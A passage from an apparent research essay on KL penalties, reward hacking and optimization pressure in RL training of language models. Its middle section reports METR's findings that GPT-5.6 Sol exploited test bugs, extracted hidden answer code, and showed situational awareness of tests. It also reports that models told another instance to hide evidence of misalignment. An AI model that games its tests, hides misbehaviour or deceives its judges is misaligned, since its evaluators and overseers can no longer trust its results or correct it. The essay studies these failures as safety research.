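| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse, which supports the idea of staying near a reference, but the penalties differed in how much they let the agent improve. In the insulin task, a penalty on actions left the agent no better than the reference, while a chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The chi-squared penalty achieved 84% in the traffic task but only 11% in the pandemic task.

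These figures probably overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each comes from whichever of several penalty weights scored best on the true reward. A developer who could measure true reward well enough to choose the weight this way would have little need for a proxy. The paper's claim that penalizing visited states consistently works better than penalizing actions depends on the version of the penalty. In traffic, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18, well below the same penalty on actions.

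For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalties on actions and on visited states are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ as developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools. KL penalties may therefore succeed with chatbots partly because the chatbot gives only one reply, whereas an agent takes many actions.

The tomato result is also encouraging because the penalty kept the robot useful even though the sprinkler, a harmless version of Jenner and Treutlein's tampered sensors, fooled the proxy. This worked because the designers' description of the state included the robot's position. An agent with internet access changes things that its logs never record, and a discriminator trained on those logs can't penalize those changes. The discriminator is also another learned score that training can teach the policy to fool. The effects of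 actions therefore weaken the analogy with image generation, and penalties on visited states partly make up for this in environments that developers can describe well.

### A judge who can be shown a false front

Much of what matters about an agent's actions can't be observed directly, so people judging its work often rely on reports, measurements or demonstrations, all of which the agent may have produced.

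Gao made this argument to Cannell in 2022. He assumed a better judge than any developer has, replacing the learned score with an army of perfect human labellers and ignoring cost. Even then, he expected that optimizing a network for outcomes the labellers rated as good would end very badly by default, because people can be tricked about whether an outcome is good. His example was a Potemkin village, a false front put up to impress visitors. He argued that people who give an AI a very hard task need to be at least as hard to deceive as the task is to do.

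The formula for the tilted distribution shows why this condition matters. When two outcomes get the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the prior, at any optimization pressure. Suppose the reference policy achieves a real solution once in a billion attempts and a convincing fake once in a million. If the judges can't tell them apart, 99.9% of apparent successes will be fakes, whatever value of β the developer chooses. If the judges improve and catch 99 of every 100 kinds of fake, the remaining fakes are still ten times as common as real solutions, and 91% of apparent successes are false. As the task gets harder, real solutions become rarer, so the judges have to improve to keep the share of false successes from rising.

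Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion in a conversation about Grace's essay and in the comments that followed. He argued that a system that has learned how people act could also learn which actions would look good to the people judging it. Training on their judgments then rewards whatever they would believe is best, which may differ from what is best. He didn't expect this with faces, because making a convincing face is much simpler than deceiving people about one. Ronny Fernandez, who defended Grace's analogy in the conversation, accepted that results are harder to judge than faces. He gave the example of a room that is supposed to contain a diamond, which can still look right after the diamond is gone.

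Erdil also considered how much harm a mistake does. He guessed that a million portraits from Grace's website would include one or two that looked very unrealistic. Those portraits do almost no harm, and developers can use them to improve the model. An agent with the same error rate would have about a 1% chance of making at least one mistake in 10,000 actions, and a single mistake might be catastrophic.

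### Cannell's replies

Cannell asked why an AI would build Potemkin villages at all. If it did so because it secretly had other goals, he thought developers could discover this by testing the AI in a sealed simulation. Developers could also generate and evaluate far more plans than they carried out.

He thought the "maximally facelike" picture was the wrong comparison for a dangerous planner, because a grotesque face is like an unrealistic plan, which fails. He compared a dangerous plan to an extremely realistic picture of a corpse, made for a user who had asked for a happy person. He thought this happens when the generator is strong and the discriminator is too weak to tell good results from bad ones. His remedy was to keep improving the discriminator along with the generator.

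Cannell had reason to be optimistic about this. Programs became very good at recognizing images well before they could generate realistic ones. If the same is true of plans, developers will have systems that recognize bad plans before they have systems that produce very capable ones. He thought safety mostly requires recognizing bad plans.

The reply about hidden goals only partly answers Gao's argument. Ordinary optimization can produce a Potemkin village without any hidden goal or intent to deceive, as with the robot in the sprinkler, because the training reinforces fakes that get high scores.

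The corpse picture is a better account of the danger than the grotesque face, but it places the whole difficulty in the discriminator, as Gao did. It also relies on an advantage of pictures, which is that any user would notice a corpse. As with the tampered sensors, a discriminator trained on people's judgments can't correct those judgments where they are wrong. The history of image recognition is only weak evidence that it could, because the labels on photographs were mostly right and people could check them by looking.

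Testing in a simulation is the most promising of his replies, because developers can inspect what an agent's own report would leave out. It works as long as the simulation records the effects that matter and the agent behaves there as it would outside.

### Agents that cheat on their tests

Developers and evaluators now encounter these problems in practice. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

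METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

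The estimate of Sol's ability therefore depends mostly on what METR does with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The suite also has few such tasks, with only five of 228 designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. In 2025, METR was able to estimate the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

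The first and last rows of the table describe the same runs but differ by a factor of at least 24. The larger number comes from checking only whether the tests passed, and the smaller one from also checking how Sol passed them. Even the smaller number may be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success.

In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, models tried to instruct another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR also reported that attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions had become more frequent. It found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had found it. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. A developer who sets the optimization pressure by watching the rate of detected cheating would face the same ambiguity,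 since the rate falls both when the agent becomes honest and when it gets better at hiding its cheating.

METR also saw substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. This is a problem for Cannell's sealed simulations, because developers learn little from a simulation if the agent recognizes it and behaves differently inside.

These findings are limited evidence about KL penalties. METR's post doesn't discuss such penalties or how strongly OpenAI restrained Sol's training, so we can't attribute the cheating to a weak penalty. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that this changed none of its conclusions. The case does show that a capable agent will sometimes use a forbidden method to reach a score, and that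 a careful evaluator may then be unable to say how capable the agent is.

The analogy fails for tasks whose results people can't check independently, because the agent can deceive the judge. The guidance sweeps and the maze experiments relied on measures that the system couldn't tamper with, and a developer without such a measure can't tell when to stop increasing the optimization pressure. The analogy works better where the agent can't tamper with the evidence, as when a program must pass tests on a separate machine, or a bridge must carry a load while engineers who didn't help build it watch.

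## Keeping the constraint when it costs performance

A user who sets the guidance scale too high gets garish pictures and turns it down. Developers of agents have the same reason to limit optimization when too much of it visibly spoils the results. But if the damage is hidden and a test score keeps rising, the constraint seems only to reduce performance. Several developers of open models publish training settings that show whether and how they use the KL penalty, but these settings are not evidence of what closed laboratories do.

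### The penalty in published recipes

The original RLHF setups, such as the 2020 summarization models, used the KL penalty to guard against errors in a learned reward, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives that reason. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) kept the penalty in GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* set β, the penalty's coefficient, to 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites as an example of a common value.

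Developers then loosened the penalty for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a β of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. One of its models, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At that β, one point of reward is worth 1,000 nats of divergence, four times as much as the badly over-optimized summarization policy used. (GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the exact exchange rate varies.)

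*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction "is not necessary". This explains why the penalty would hinder such a model, but it doesn't show that moving far is harmless. The full recipe raised the AIME score from 30 to 50, which the paper attributes to five other changes, added one at a time. It doesn't separately measure the effect of removing the penalty.

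DAPO still clips each update, so training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 28% in a round. But clipping doesn't limit the total change over a run, so a token that starts with a one-in-a-million chance could reach 10% in about 47 rounds.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. It also corrected GRPO's estimate of the divergence. If the policy samples a word to which it gives a probability of 0.1% and the reference gives 10%, the old estimate pushes the word's probability back up with a weight of 99, while the exact gradient has a weight of 4.6. Noise in the old estimate may therefore explain some of the performance loss attributed to the penalty in earlier recipes.

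*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, calls removing the KL penalty common practice. It reports that the removal allowed freer updates without causing over-optimization or instability. *DeepTool* (2026), a training recipe for models that use software tools, also removes the penalty by setting its coefficient, β, to zero.

### Why a checkable reward seems safer

Unlike a reward model, a rule that checks the final answer against the known one works equally well however far the policy has moved from its reference, so much of the usual case for a KL penalty doesn't apply.

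*DeepSeek-R1* used such rules for maths, code and logic because its developers had seen large-scale training exploit neural reward models. They still needed learned rewards for general helpfulness and safety, but limited the pressure on them by using them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

A rule can also be gamed, because it covers only part of what people want. A correct answer can follow from bad reasoning, and a program can pass its tests by exploiting them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. R1-Zero earned reward only for correct answers in the right format, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though this made performance slightly worse. Like image users, they accepted the loss because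 anyone who read the output could see the defect, and a hidden defect wouldn't have given them the same reason to accept it.

### Whether training adds abilities

How much a tight constraint limits performance depends on how rarely the model produces good solutions before training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

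The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

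Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and cuts the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had reached their correct answers by luck. They read the reasoning behind one base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in a maths set, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses. They concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely and added no new ones. By contrast, teaching a model with a stronger model's reasoning improved its results at every k.

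They also tried a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. Pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This is surprising because staying near the base model should preserve its variety. The result comes from a single comparison, but at the least, a weak penalty doesn't reliably protect the range of problems a model can solve.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum could plausibly do this because, with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from a question until at least one sampled answer is right. If the base model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 samples includes a success only 0.16% of the time. Practice on easier questions could raise that rate until the model starts to solve the hard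 question during training too.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference model's. Both sides can accept this, because repeated amplification could make an almost impossible solution common. Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. The solution's original rarity is therefore what matters for the constraint. Yue and colleagues used fairly small models and short training runs by current standards, and they left open whether longer training would change the result.

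### What a tight constraint would cost

We can quantify this dispute with the formula for the tilted distribution. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. The table shows how often the optimal policy would succeed and how much divergence would be needed to succeed every time.

| Base model's success rate | Nats needed to always succeed | Success at β = 1 | Success at β = 0.1 | Success at β = 0.04 |
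|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 23% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 256 | 5.5 | 1% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 7% |

If Yue and colleagues are right, most of what reinforcement learning achieves falls in the first two rows. A β of 0.1, 100 times the value in DeepSeek-R1, would then lose at most about 1% of successes. But if training can find solutions that the base model would almost never produce, the same β would rule them out.

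The table treats each question separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. A real network changes its answers to many questions at once and probably needs more divergence than the table shows. The nominal β can also be misleading. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports experiments on small models in which a penalty with a β of 1 barely changed the number of successes needed for learning when each response's advantage was divided by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. One likely reason is that the division enlarges the advantage of rare successes, making it about four times as large when one response in 16 is correct.

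### Why developers reset the reference

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why developers choose such weak penalties when so little divergence is enough in theory. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training raises the average reward at every step, but it first moves probability toward answers that are merely good. The best answer becomes extremely rare, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps.

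A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this. To end within ε of the best possible reward, training needs a penalty weight β of roughly ε or less, which is too weak to keep the best answer common during training. A stronger penalty would keep the policy close to the base model but stop it from getting that close to the best possible reward.

They solve this by resetting the reference to the latest policy after each round, which makes a β of around 1 workable. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy's reward after t rounds is at most β × ln(6)/t below the best reward in this example. With β at 1, about 180 rounds bring it within 0.01.

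ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, periodically resets its reference. Huang and colleagues cite its developers' reason, which is that they observed that a penalty toward a fixed reference can come to dominate the training objective and slow learning.

Resets make training easier without keeping the final policy any closer to the base model. 180 rounds at a β of 1 have the same target as one round at a β of about 0.006, by the earlier result on accumulated pressure. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contain 26 stretches of 400, which together would match one round at a β of about 0.00004 if each had reached its optimum. The best answer in the theory is the one with the highest reward. If that answer is an exploit that the base model sometimes produces, resets help training reach it, which removes some of the accidental protection that poor training gives.

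With learned rewards, though, slow resets may help in a different way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference with keeping it fixed and lowering the penalty to β/i in round i. The two methods have the same theoretical optimum in every round, but resets performed better. The paper suggests that resets keep the policy near responses on which the reward model worked well in the previous round. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter summarizer, longer gaps between resets gave a higher gold reward at the same divergence. This fits the image experiments, where a fast-moving reference did more damage than a slow one.

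Some resets happen outside the reinforcement learning run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes training separate specialists with large-scale reinforcement learning, then using their outputs to train the model that enters the final reinforcement learning stage. A penalty for diverging from that starting model would restrain only the final stage, and the reference would already contain whatever the specialists had learned, including any exploits.

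### Whether useful agents need stronger pressure

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, argued in the 2022 debate that systems that imitate a distribution seem robust only because they are limited. He thought that surpassing human performance requires either hand-built combinations of systems or something like reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning quickly shows the failures people worry about.

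R1-Zero fits part of this. Its developers skipped training on human-written reasoning because they thought human patterns might limit exploration, and the model beat the average human competitor on AIME. It also soon showed a defect that its reward didn't penalize. But the result doesn't show that such weak restraint was necessary. The base model already solved 15.6% of the problems on an average attempt, and for problems like those the table shows near-perfect success at a β of 0.1.

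The argument for moderate optimization pressure is that too much makes a system less useful as well as less safe, as it did with the maze planners and the summarization models. In such cases, a developer who can measure true value has a selfish reason to stop optimizing near its peak.

Developers also have other ways to improve performance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its gains came almost entirely from better training tasks and environments, with no new training algorithm. A developer under competitive pressure can therefore try improving tasks and environments before weakening a constraint.

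This incentive disappears when the harm falls outside everything the developer measures. For the problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.04 raises success from 69% to nearly 100%, and this gain appears on a benchmark immediately. If the lower β also makes a hidden exploit common, the benchmark score does not reflect that harm. Habryka's argument is strongest for tasks like those in the table's last row, where even an honest developer would have to accept a large loss in performance to keep the constraint.

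*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) shows how a developer can keep a penalty and avoid most of the performance loss it would cause. It penalizes departures from the original model with a coefficient of 0.1, but only on tokens whose advantage is exactly zero, meaning the reward pushes them neither up nor down. This penalty helps the model retain its general behaviour but would do little against an exploit, because the tokens that earn the extra reward have a positive advantage and are not penalized. To restrain exploits, a developer would have to penalize the rewarded tokens as well and accept a lower score on some tasks.
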